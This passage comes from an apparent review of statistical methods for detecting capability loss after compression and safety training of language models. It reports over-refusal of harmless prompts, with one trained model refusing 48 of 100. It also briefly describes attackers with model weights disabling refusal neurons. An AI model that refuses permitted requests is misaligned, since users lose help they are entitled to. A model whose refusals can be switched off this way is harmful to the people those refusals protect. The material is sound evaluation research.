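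Wang also gives a rule of thumb for estimating the discordance rate before running a pilot. On many tests, the variance of the paired difference is close to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, this gives 16% discordance, and a 2-point margin then requires about 2,470 items. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when the models do little better than guessing. Wang didn't adjust any of his figures for clusters.

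With enough answers per question, even a trivial difference between two models becomes statistically significant. Wang gives the example of two models with a 60% and a 61% chance of success on each of 100 questions.

### Small tests

The usual confidence interval, about two standard errors either side of the estimate, assumes that the average score follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation only when there are many items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this interval on simulated results, for which they knew the true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 sets in all, and counted how often the interval contained the true accuracy.

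At 100 items, the 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and on smaller tests they contained it less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. For related items, even the clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow. In the simulations of paired comparisons, every method except the Bayesian ones performed badly on small tests.

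The usual interval fails most clearly when a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats every accuracy as equally likely. For 20 out of 20, both intervals start at about 84%. For paired comparisons, they recommend a Bayesian calculation that allows for the correlation between the two models' scores.

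The same thing happens in a paired comparison when the versions never disagree. If they match on all 100 items, the estimated loss and its standard error are both zero, but this doesn't prove that the models are identical. If the new version had really lost 3% of all such items, a sample of 100 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. Even with no disagreements, a developer needs 149 items to rule out a 2-point loss at the 5% level and 299 to rule out a 1-point loss.

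Small samples are also a problem in large benchmarks when the claim is about one part of the benchmark. Bowyer and colleagues count an average of 55 questions per task in LiveBench, a regularly updated benchmark. A separate margin for chemistry may therefore be tested on only a few dozen questions.

Free software now covers most of these methods. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a library that computes Wilson intervals, paired tests and resampling by cluster from a table of item scores. The library's quick formula for the number of items treats the two models' results as independent samples, so it usually overestimates how many items a paired test needs. A slower simulation in the library accounts for correlation between the results.

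Another way to get more from limited data is to fit a regression model to the individual scores. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes generalized linear mixed models for this. These estimate each language model's capability and each question's difficulty, and use the two to calculate the chance of a right answer.

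A test score can be used to estimate either benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions in the test, so only answer noise makes it uncertain. Generalized accuracy is performance on all similar questions, so question noise adds to the uncertainty. A difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. A claim that a safety intervention preserved a capability nearly always concerns generalized accuracy, since users don't ask the benchmark's questions.

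Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the regression's estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging but had narrower intervals. The regression also separated the two kinds of noise. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles, but answered each table question more consistently. Extra answers per question would therefore help more on the logic puzzles.

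The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, which the analyst can only partly check. For example, the assumption that each question has a single difficulty for all models could easily fail after a safety intervention. A regression that makes this assumption cannot represent an easy chemistry question that only the new version refuses, unless the analyst adds a term for the topic.

### How scoring errors shrink a loss

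Whoever or whatever scores the answers will sometimes get one wrong. Sensitivity is the probability that the scorer accepts a right answer, and specificity is the probability that it rejects a wrong one. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, the scorer accepts a share sensitivity × *p* of all answers correctly and a share (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*) by mistake. Adding these and collecting the terms in *p* gives

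scored accuracy = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *p*.

Now subtract the new version's scored accuracy from the old version's. If the scorer is equally reliable on both, the first term cancels, leaving

scored loss = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true loss.

This shrinking is called attenuation. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, derives the same factor for comparisons that use an automated grader and traces it to medical statistics of the 1950s. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the factor is 0.8. True accuracies of 80% and 78% become scored accuracies of 74.0% and 72.4%, so a 2-point loss is measured as 1.6 points.

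To keep the margin at 2 points of true loss, the developer has to test against 1.6 points of scored loss. The errors also create false disagreements. Suppose that the scorer's mistakes on the two versions are independent and that the true discordance is 10%. On the 90% of items where the versions really agree, the scorer reports a disagreement whenever it misjudges exactly one of the two answers, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. On the other 10%, it reports a disagreement if it judges both answers correctly or both wrongly, with a probability of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The scored discordance is

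0.9 × 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.244, or 24.4%.

With these two changes, the formula for 80% power gives

*n* = 6.18 × 0.244 / 0.016² ≈ 5,893 items,

compared with 1,546 for perfect scoring. By a result in Li's paper, the power of such a test equals that of a perfectly scored test with *N* × *r*² items, where *r* is the correlation between the scored and the true differences. Here *r*² is 0.26, so 1,000 imperfectly scored items are worth about 260.

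Other errors, such as a wrong answer key, affect both versions alike. In the simplest case, the scorer reverses its verdict on both answers to 10% of the items. Agreements between the versions still count as agreements and disagreements as disagreements, but a tenth of the disagreements now favour the wrong version. The measured loss shrinks by the same factor of 0.8 while the discordance stays at 10%, so the developer needs 2,416 items.

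| Scoring errors | A true 2-point loss appears as | Items if errors are independent | Items if both versions share the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 points | 1,546 | 1,546 |
| 1% | 1.96 points | 1,865 | 1,610 |
| 3% | 1.88 points | 2,564 | 1,750 |
| 5% | 1.80 points | 3,359 | 1,909 |
| 10% | 1.60 points | 5,893 | 2,416 |
| 20% | 1.20 points | 15,285 | 4,294 |

Independent scoring errors do the most harm when the intervention changes little. At 5% true discordance, a scorer with a 10% error rate raises the requirement from 773 items to 5,120, because most of the observed disagreements are scoring errors. Shared errors require fewer extra items but are harder to notice, because they don't add the discordance that might have alerted the developer.

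### When errors are uneven

The measured difference depends on the factor for items on which the versions disagree. Li shows that a scorer's accuracy on the other items has no effect on the expected difference, provided that the scorer's errors depend only on the item and on whether the answer is right. The items on which the versions disagree may well be the hardest to score. If the factor is 0.9 over the whole test but 0.6 on those items, a 2-point loss appears as 1.2 points.

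The scorer may also be more accurate on the items the new version gained than on those it lost. In the thousand-item example, the new version lost 58 items and gained 42. With a factor of 0.6 on the lost items and 0.9 on the gained ones, the expected scored counts are about 35 lost and 38 gained, so a net loss of 16 items looks like a net gain of 3.

Safety training can also change how reliably the scorer judges the model, for example by making answers longer or more hedged. Suppose true accuracy falls from 80% to 78% and sensitivity stays at 90%, but the scorer accepts 20% of the new version's wrong answers instead of 10%. Scored accuracy then rises from 74.0% to 74.6%. Conversely, if true accuracy stays at 80% but sensitivity drops from 90% to 88% because the new answers look unfamiliar, scored accuracy falls by 1.6 points. Yuan's exact-match scorer wrongly rejected correct answers in this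 way on a larger scale. Adding test items doesn't reduce bias in either direction.

### Correcting the threshold

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out a correction for the simpler claim that one model's failure rate is below a limit. People label a small sample of answers, and the developer uses their labels to estimate how often an automated grader flags real failures and how often it flags good answers. The limit then becomes

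rate of false flags + (rate of true flags − rate of false flags) × limit.

If the grader flags 90% of failures and 10% of good answers, a limit of 25% failures corresponds to 30% flagged answers. The test also has to allow for chance, including chance in the human sample, so with 10,000 graded answers and 100 human labels, the model passes only if the grader flags fewer than about 25% of its answers. If the developer knew the grader's error rates exactly, the model would pass with 29% flagged, a difference due almost entirely to the size of the human sample.

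To compare two versions, the developer makes the corresponding correction by multiplying the margin by the attenuation factor. If the grader is equally reliable on both versions, a modest sample of human-labelled answers is enough to estimate the factor. With 200 labelled answers, 160 of them right, the factor of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.05, which changes a 2-point margin by only 0.1 points. If the developer can't assume equal reliability and corrects each version's score separately, with 200 labels for each, the labels alone give the difference a standard error of nearly 4 points, which is far too large for a 2-point margin.

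### The effect of leaving scoring errors uncorrected

Suppose the scorer makes independent errors on 10% of answers from both versions, and the developer does not correct for them. With 1,546 items, the power of a one-sided test to detect a true loss of 2 points falls from 80% to 36%. A report of "no significant loss" becomes more likely, even though the models have not changed.

A non-inferiority test gives some protection, because the additional discordance widens the interval. With 1,546 items, an intervention that did no harm would pass only 48% of the time. But an intervention that lowers the true score by exactly 2 points passes 9% of the time, when it should pass 5%. That rate rises to 20% with 10,000 items and 82% with 100,000, because a larger test measures the scored loss of 1.6 points more precisely, and 1.6 is inside the uncorrected margin.

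## Experiments where the true change is known: reruns and compressed models

A developer doesn't know how much capability a safety intervention really removes, so the result alone can't show whether the test works. The developer can check the test on reruns and compressed models. When a developer runs the same model twice, the true change is zero, so a sound test should find no loss. Compression makes a model cheaper to run by storing its numbers less precisely or removing some of them, so heavy compression should reduce accuracy. Nobody knows exactly by how much, but a test that misses this damage would probably also miss damage from safety training.

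### Running an unchanged model again

A language model can give different answers to the same question even at temperature zero. A computer rounds after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware, the software and the other requests the machine is handling. Kübler and colleagues measured the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They tested it on 25,282 items from six benchmarks, then repeated the test four times: once with nothing changed, once with different serving software, once on a single processor instead of eight, and once on an older type of processor.

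Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the items flipped. In the plain rerun, 163 items went from right to wrong and 168 went from wrong to right. Of these 331 flips, 328 were on MATH, a set of hard problems that the model answers with a written solution, and four of the other five benchmarks had none. One early rounding difference can change the rest of a long solution.

Even a harmless intervention will change some written answers from right to wrong or wrong to right. The plain rerun did this on 6.6% of the MATH items. At that rate, a test with a 2-point margin requires about 1,000 items even if the intervention has no effect.

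Scores vary more for models that reason at length before answering. Kübler and colleagues cite earlier work in which technical changes that should be lossless shifted the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%. When they reran gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, its score rose by 0.47 points, even though the evaluation averaged 24 answers to every question.

A developer can run the same check before testing a safety intervention. If two runs of the unchanged model differ by more than chance would explain, the problem is in the settings or the scoring, and the developer should fix it first.

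### Detecting the loss from compression

Kübler and colleagues use the exact one-sided McNemar test to detect a loss. This is the coin-toss calculation from the thousand-item example, except that only losses count as evidence against the compressed model. The p value is therefore the probability of getting at least *b* heads in *b* + *c* tosses. The p values for the four harmless repeats ranged from 0.56 to 0.92, so the test raised no false alarms.

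The researchers then tested 13 compressed models. The table shows seven of them and the plain rerun. The p values are for all the benchmarks pooled, and the last column gives the tightest non-inferiority margin, calculated from the published counts with the earlier formula.

| Model | Loss (points) | Discordance | p value | Tightest margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, plain rerun | −0.02 | 1.3% | 0.63 | 0.10 |
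| 8B, 8-bit floating point | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 8B, 8-bit weights | 0.11 | 4.5% | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| 8B, 8-bit cache | 0.79 | 9.0% | 0.00002 | 1.10 |
| 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.00001 | 2.10 |
| 8B, half the weights removed | 2.59 | 21.0% | below 0.00001 | 3.07 |
| 70B, 8-bit cache | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 | 0.52 |
| 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | 0.61 | 4.2% | 0.00001 | 0.84 |

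The cache holds intermediate results for text the model has already read. At the 5% level, the pooled test flagged seven of the 13 compressed models, including all three with 4-bit weights. The score of one of those three, the 70-billion-parameter model, fell from 57% to 18%. The same compressed model scored much higher on other serving software, so the researchers suspect a software bug. A test for lost capability can therefore catch deployment mistakes as well as damage to the model.

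The smallest loss the test flagged was 0.29 points, for the 70B model with an 8-bit cache, which lost 453 items and gained 395. This result used 20,282 items because the researchers dropped the MATH benchmark, where a parsing mismatch had left even the uncompressed 70B model with a score near zero. The p value of 0.025 is modest evidence when the study tests 13 models.

Most of the flagged models would still pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points. The 8B model with an 8-bit cache almost certainly got worse, but the data rule out a loss of more than about 1.1 points. Kübler and colleagues are testing whether an optimisation that should be lossless really is, so any reliably detected loss matters to them. For a developer who accepts a small loss in return for safety, the last column of the table is the relevant one.

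The researchers also limited gpt-oss-20B to a quarter of its usual context, the amount of text it can work with at once. Its score fell by 7 points, and the test clearly detected the drop. None of the experiments includes a small loss of known size, such as half a point, so the test's power to detect small losses is known only from calculation.

### Combining several benchmarks

Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the counts from six benchmarks into one verdict. The pooled test adds up the lost and gained items and treats the benchmarks as one large test. The max drop test takes the benchmark with the largest loss, measured in standard errors, and simulates how large the worst loss would be if every flip were equally likely to be a loss or a gain. Fisher's method calculates a p value for each benchmark and combines the logarithms of all six.

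In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, the pooled test had the most power when every benchmark got slightly worse, and the max drop test had the most when only one did. Fisher's method came between them in both cases. The researchers suggest flagging a model if any of the three tests gives a p value below 5%. This could raise the false positive rate to as much as 15%, although the simulated rate was lower.

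For the 8B model with 8-bit weights, the result depended heavily on the choice of test. The pooled test gave a p value of 0.21, but the max drop test and Fisher's method both gave about 0.01. This was mainly because of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, on which the model lost 17 items and gained only 4. The result could be a real loss on one benchmark or a false alarm. Under the any-of-three rule, one or two false alarms among 13 models would be unsurprising.

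Refusal training is likely to cause uneven losses, so the max drop test deserves more weight for safety interventions than for compression, if the developer scores each subject separately. Even compression caused uneven losses. The 8B model with 4-bit weights lost 1.7 points overall but 4.0 on MATH and 3.9 on IFEval, which tests instruction following.

### Why counting flips is not enough

In an earlier paper, *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta and colleagues at Microsoft argue that a compressed model should imitate the original, so a good measure should count every departure from it. They recommend judging compressed models by the flip rate and the KL divergence, which measures how much the two versions' probabilities for each next word differ. The two measures agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.98 on MMLU.

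They also explain why a compressed model gains nearly as many correct answers as it loses. When a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, it usually gives the chosen option a much higher probability than the runner-up. When it is wrong, the lead is smaller, so the rounding errors from compression change wrong answers more easily. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B, 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones changed. If the original model was right on 60% of items, the compressed version would lose 3.0 points from the changed right answers. The changed wrong answers would make up 5.3% of items, and if somewhat more than a third of them became correct, the compressed version would regain about 2 points.

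To find out whether flips matter to users, Dutta and colleagues tested the models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations, with GPT-4 as the grader. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 before compression, 7.06 in an 8-bit version and 7.02 in a 4-bit version, although its accuracy on MMLU changed by less than 1 point. Some smaller models scored higher after compression, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. Because of the same noise, a drop of 0.4 on 80 conversations is weak evidence of damage. The researchers describe flips only as a warning that behaviour has changed.

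Kübler and colleagues object that flips also occur when nothing has changed, and their results show that the flip rate can be misleading. The 8B model with 8-bit floating point had a flip rate of 8.7% and the one with an 8-bit cache had a rate of 9.0%, but only the model with the 8-bit cache had lost accuracy. The 70B model with 8-bit weights and activations lost 0.61 points with a flip rate of 4.2%. It would pass both rules of thumb that Kübler and colleagues took from the earlier paper, a loss of at most 2 points and a flip rate below 5%.

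The change in score depends on the balance between lost and gained items. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) counts the two separately, as "drops" and "leapfrogs". KL divergence doesn't show this balance. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that KL divergence tracks the amount of disagreement rather than its direction.

### How much compressed models disagree with their originals

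Singh collected published item-level results for 1,707 pairs, each a compressed model and its original on one task. The median discordance was 12.0%, about five times the median change in score of 2.2 points. In 145 pairs the two models had exactly the same score, but in 128 of these they got different items right.

The factor of five partly reflects the size of the tests, since many of the pairs have few items. With 12% discordance and about 110 items, chance alone would produce a median change of 2.2 points even if compression did no harm. On a larger test the net change would shrink and the ratio would grow, so the ratio can't be used to convert one figure into the other.

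Small tests also explain why so many of the comparisons are inconclusive. Among the 1,398 pairs from a public leaderboard, mostly community compressions of models from 2023, the data established equivalence within 2 points for 5% and a significant difference for 27%. The other 69% were inconclusive. Among the 309 pairs from a company's more recent releases, 78% were inconclusive, even though median discordance was only 4.8%.

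Singh used the observed discordance to calculate how many items each benchmark needs for a one-sided non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points. His counts give the test 80% power if the true loss is zero.

| Benchmark | Median discordance | Items needed | Items at upper-quartile discordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 3.4% | 519 | 681 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 4.8% | 749 | 1,035 |
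| MMLU-Pro | 5.3% | 827 | 913 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 7.7% | 1,184 | 3,068 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 9.2% | 1,416 | 3,422 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 4,005 |

GPQA is harder than MMLU but needs about a third as many items, because its discordance is lower.

These figures may not apply to other test setups. The MMLU-Pro row is based on only five pairs, and discordance can change with the answer format. When Kübler and colleagues used a version of MMLU-Pro on which the model writes out its answer, the 4-bit model flipped 20.5% of the items, compared with 10.3% in their main experiment. At 20.5% discordance, a 2-point margin needs nearly 3,200 items instead of 827. A developer should therefore measure discordance with the same answer format as the final test.

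On this written version, they also tried removing items that are unlikely to flip. They ran the uncompressed model ten times at a temperature of 0.3 and found 5,604 of the 12,032 items on which the score never changed. The shortened test kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights and 89% of those caused by the 8-bit cache. (The paper says that 6,807 items remained, but subtraction gives 6,428.)

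### Variation from training and scoring

Some compression methods use a small sample of text to adjust the model. Singh compared two of them, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two benchmarks, repeating the comparison with five samples from the same collection and giving both methods the same sample each time. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the sample. The MMLU score of one model compressed with GPTQ varied by 6.4 points depending only on the sample.

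Three of the five reversals were on GSM8K, where the test had 1,000 items, too few to measure most of the differences between methods. The evidence from MMLU, with 14,042 items, is stronger. Averaging over the five samples made the ranking more stable in most cases.

Safety training involves random choices too, such as the order of the training examples. To show that one finished model has kept its capability, a developer needs to test only that model. To show that a training method preserves capability, the developer also needs to run the training several times, because adding test items doesn't measure how much the result varies from run to run.

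Scoring settings can matter even more. In Singh's study, the accuracy of one small model on GSM8K rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when he changed the rule for extracting the final answer from the same output. This is one model on one task, but the 33-point difference was larger than any effect of compression in the study. He also tried five changes to the evaluation settings on samples of 200 to 400 items. Each flipped 0.8 to 1.6 times as many items as compression typically did.

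Extracting answers from both versions with the same rule removes much of this problem, unless the intervention changes how the model writes its answers, as the training in Yuan's study did.

### What published claims reported

Singh's audit covered 16 claims of equivalence from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation, and found that none declared a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that was a result of the test. No source released item-level results for the tasks in its claim, although three released them for other tasks.

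Of the 11 claims that gave enough information to check, ten were based on tests with at least as many items as Singh's formula requires for a 2-point margin. The original GPTQ paper used 1,838 items, fewer than the required 2,010. None of the 11 sources reported discordance, so Singh estimated it from his collection of pairs. If his estimate had been slightly lower, the GPTQ paper's test would also have been large enough.

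Whether a test looked large enough depended heavily on the margin. At one point Singh used the largest difference each source reported as the margin for that source, and by that standard five tests looked too small. He later withdrew that analysis because nobody had chosen those measured differences as tolerances.

He proposes a reporting standard of five lines:

1. Declare a margin.
2. Run the paired equivalence test at that margin.
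3. Report the discordance rate beside the net change.
4. State how many items the test used and how many it needed.
5. Release the results for each item.

All five lines of the standard apply equally well to a safety intervention, though the second should use a non-inferiority test if only losses matter. The fifth is the most useful to outsiders, because anyone with the item-level results can calculate the discordance and test a different margin. The standard doesn't cover scoring, even though changing the extraction rule had the largest effect in Singh's own study. Publishing that rule and the model's full answers would let others rescore the test.

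Evaluation software has begun to include paired tests, but developers can easily misread the output. NVIDIA's *Comparing Evaluation Runs* documents a tool that applies the exact McNemar test and returns one of four verdicts. "Pass" means there was no evidence of a meaningful loss, which by default is a loss above 5 points. A significant loss below that threshold produces a warning. With too few items, the tool returns "inconclusive", which is better than passing the model.

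The worked example in the documentation uses 500 problems. At 10% discordance, that is enough to test a margin of about 3.5 points with 80% power. A stricter margin of 1 point would require about 6,200 problems.

### Changes between model versions

Compression is meant to preserve a model's behaviour, whereas an ordinary update, such as safety training, deliberately changes it. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of model versions on 2,000 MMLU-Pro items, with ten answers per item from each version. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3, and Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5.

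The overall gains hid losses in some subjects. On the items that could show a change, Llama 3.1 got worse more often than better in physics, as did Qwen 3 in law.

Cacioli borrowed the reliable change index from clinical psychology to separate real changes from random ones. The index divides the change in an item's success rate by a standard error and counts the change as reliable if the result exceeds 1.96. By this measure, 28% of the items changed between the Qwen versions. For Llama, the paper's conflicting counts imply either 21% or 30%.

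These percentages are probably too high. The index uses one average standard error for all items, and on more than half of them both versions were always right or always wrong. That makes the standard error too small for items of medium difficulty. For Llama, a difference of two correct answers out of ten counts as reliable, but an item with an unchanged 50% chance of success would show a difference at least that large about half the time.

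Cacioli also compared the index for Llama with ordinary scoring, which used one answer per item at temperature zero. Ordinary scoring missed 179 of the 425 items that the index called changed, or 42%. It flagged 329 items, of which the index called 83 unchanged. The paper's summary describes this as falsely flagging 25% of unchanged items, but the 83 items are 25% of the flagged items. The 42% should also be read with considerable caution, because some of the "missed" changes may be noise in the index.

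The count of 329 flips is more useful than the index for planning a test. The flips make up 16.5% of the 1,997 items compared, about three times Singh's median for compressed models on MMLU-Pro. At a 16.5% flip rate, a test with a 2-point margin needs about 2,550 items.

### From compression to safety training

The exact test and the formulas for the number of items apply unchanged to safety interventions, since they depend only on the counts of lost and gained items. The discordance rates do not carry over, because a light adjustment may flip as few items as 8-bit compression, while extensive retraining may flip as many as a new model version. A developer therefore needs to estimate the rate from a pilot on a similar intervention.

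Measures of distance from the original model need more care, because a compressed model should imitate its original on every request, while a safety-trained model should answer harmful requests differently. A flip rate or KL divergence measured over all requests would therefore count a successful intervention as damage. On ordinary requests, where behaviour should stay the same, a high flip rate is still a reason to look more closely.

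Safety changes may also differ from compression in the direction of the flips. Under compression, gains offset many of the losses, but a new refusal turns a right answer into a wrong one and almost never the reverse. If an intervention caused 20 new refusals on 1,000 legitimate questions and no other flips, the one-sided p value would be about one in a million, even though the loss is only 2 percentage points. Such a loss is easy to detect, but only if the test includes the questions the model has begun to refuse.

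A rerun of the original model is also an incomplete control for safety training. It shows how much the evaluation varies, but further training on any examples could also change the score. A better control is a copy of the model that receives the same amount of training on ordinary examples. The difference between this copy's score and the safety-trained model's score estimates the loss caused by the safety content. Users still experience the whole loss relative to the original model, so the developer should test that loss against the margin.

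## Experiments on safety interventions: the losses they found and the losses they could have missed

Published experiments on safety interventions rarely specify a margin, and few include a control model that received the same amount of ordinary training. Most report a table of scores before and after the change. These scores show that the loss in capability varies widely with the model, the training method and the skill tested.

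Researchers have worried about this loss of capability since early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. OpenAI mixed general data into InstructGPT's training to limit the loss. *Bioalignment* (Northen and Wang, 2026) cites a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, which found that RLHF need not lower capability and can raise it in large models.

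### Safety fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues trained two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, to refuse each request in 10,000 samples from a safety dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the refusal. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to make the refusal more likely than an unsafe answer to the same request. The table shows one safety benchmark, StrongReject, on which a higher score means more resistance to attempts to bypass refusals. It also shows three of the six utility benchmarks, including AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding on deliberately altered text.

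| Model and training | StrongReject | MMLU | IFEval | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama, SFT | 97.3 | 70.0 | 57.1 | 41.9 |
| Llama, DPO | 97.7 | 66.2 | 41.2 | 33.2 |
| Llama, DPO with projection | 85.9 | 71.6 | 63.8 | 49.6 |
| Qwen, original | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, SFT | 90.5 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen, DPO | 63.6 | 73.4 | 63.2 | 74.6 |
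| Qwen, DPO with projection | 72.6 | 72.8 | 63.4 | 74.1 |

The tables don't give the number of test items, but a reader can work it out from the scores. Nearly all the IFEval scores correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 541, the size of that benchmark. The MMLU scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 1,400, so the test apparently used a tenth of the full set.

After DPO, Llama passed 141 fewer of the 541 instruction-following prompts, a drop of 26 points, while Qwen passed only 6 fewer. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that was harmless on one model will be harmless on another. The choice of benchmark matters as much. After SFT, Llama's MMLU score fell by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance on 1,400 questions, while its IFEval score fell by 10.2 points. A developer who ran only MMLU would probably have reported that capability was preserved.

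It is unclear what Llama lost. Since the desired answer in the training data was always a refusal, the model may have started to refuse harmless instructions, or it may have become worse at following them. None of the ten benchmarks directly counts refusals of harmless requests. The XSTest benchmark has 250 harmless prompts for measuring over-refusal, but Sun and colleagues used only its unsafe prompts.

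The rows marked "with projection" show their remedy. Training changes the weights in small steps, and the gradient is the direction in which a small step changes the error fastest. Sun and colleagues compute one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful answers. They then remove from each safety step *g* the part that lies along these directions:

projected step = *g* − (*g* · *u*<sub>1</sub>)*u*<sub>1</sub> − (*g* · *u*<sub>2</sub>)*u*<sub>2</sub>.

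Here *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the two gradients. To a first approximation, a small step in the direction that remains leaves the error on the helpful and truthful examples unchanged. The approximation applies only to those examples, and Sun and colleagues do not claim that such a step protects every skill.

DPO with projection reduced the number of IFEval prompts Llama passed by 19, compared with 141 for plain DPO. But Llama's StrongReject score was 12 points lower with projection than with plain DPO, so weaker safety training may explain some of the difference. On the unsafe XSTest prompts, however, the projected model was safer. Attributing the whole difference to projection would require comparing the two methods at the same level of safety.

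*Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) addresses a different weakness. A model's refusals often depend on a small share of its neurons, and an attacker who has the weights can switch these off. The method gradually disables these neurons during DPO training, so that the model has to learn to refuse by other means, and restores them at the end. The next table gives the changes in utility, in percentage points.

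| Model | ARC-Challenge | WinoGrande | MMLU | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00 | −1.50 | −1.77 | −2.25 | +9.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | −3.67 | +3.00 | −0.37 | +2.32 | +14.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.60 | +1.03 | −3.15 | −2.02 | +13.78 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.09 | −0.79 | +0.69 | −1.18 | +11.75 |

ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a passage, and TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko conclude that the method largely preserves general capabilities.

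Some of the losses are too large to be chance. If the evaluation used the full MMLU set of 14,042 questions, a fall of 3.15 points is a net loss of about 440 questions, which is significant however often the two versions disagree. The fall of 3.67 points on ARC-Challenge is a net loss of 43 of 1,172 questions, which is significant unless the versions disagree on more than 41% of the questions. People can reasonably debate whether much better resistance to attack justifies such losses, but nobody set a margin for acceptable loss that would settle the question.

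For Gemma, they also ran a control with the same training but without disabling any neurons. The WinoGrande score fell by 0.39 points in the control, compared with 1.50 for the full method. The difference is only 14 questions out of 1,267, so it could be chance.

They measured over-refusal on 100 harmless XSTest prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. Refusals rose from 2 to 4 for Gemma, stayed at 4 for Llama 3.2, and fell from 5 to 1 for Llama 3 and from 3 to 1 for Qwen. Four refusals in 100 are compatible with a true rate between about 1.6% and 9.8%, by the Wilson interval. The training data also included the other 150 harmless XSTest prompts, so the models may over-refuse more often on other kinds of sensitive questions.

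The same comparison shows why utility scores need to be reported with an over-refusal test. Llama 3 8B trained with a rival method, Deep Refusal, scored 5 points above the original model on WinoGrande and nearly 8 above it on HellaSwag, but refused 48 of the 100 harmless prompts.

### Changing the pretraining data

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, intervened much earlier. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied what the training texts said about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI systems by filtering out about 9% of the documents. For others, they added synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. They added these throughout training, only in the last tenth of it, or in a short extra stage at the end.

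To measure the effect on safety, they wrote 4,174 questions that each offer a well-behaved and a misaligned action. On the main set, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, and the model that saw good examples throughout training 9%. All the models then went through the same fine-tuning before the utility tests, which gave these scores:

| Training data | MMLU | ARC-Easy | GSM8K | PIQA | IFEval | Average of seven |
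|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Filtered | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Good examples throughout | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Good examples in last tenth | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Good examples in extra stage | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. The average also includes two benchmarks not shown here, PopQA (obscure facts) and CUTE (spelling and characters).

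Filtering lowered scores only slightly on these tests, with the largest drop on CUTE, from 0.33 to 0.28. The model that saw good examples throughout lost 11 points on both ARC-Easy and PIQA. Tice and colleagues describe the overall loss as a "minimal safety tax" of at most 4 points on average, but say the results vary notably between benchmarks. They ran the utility tests mainly to check that differences in capability did not explain the differences in behaviour.

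They suggest that some of the losses may reflect the order in which the models saw the training data. This could apply to the model that saw good examples throughout, which had its own pretraining run. It explains the losses of the two late-stage models less well, because both started from the same pretrained model as the unfiltered one. Each lost 6 points on MMLU, though the paper describes MMLU scores as largely consistent.

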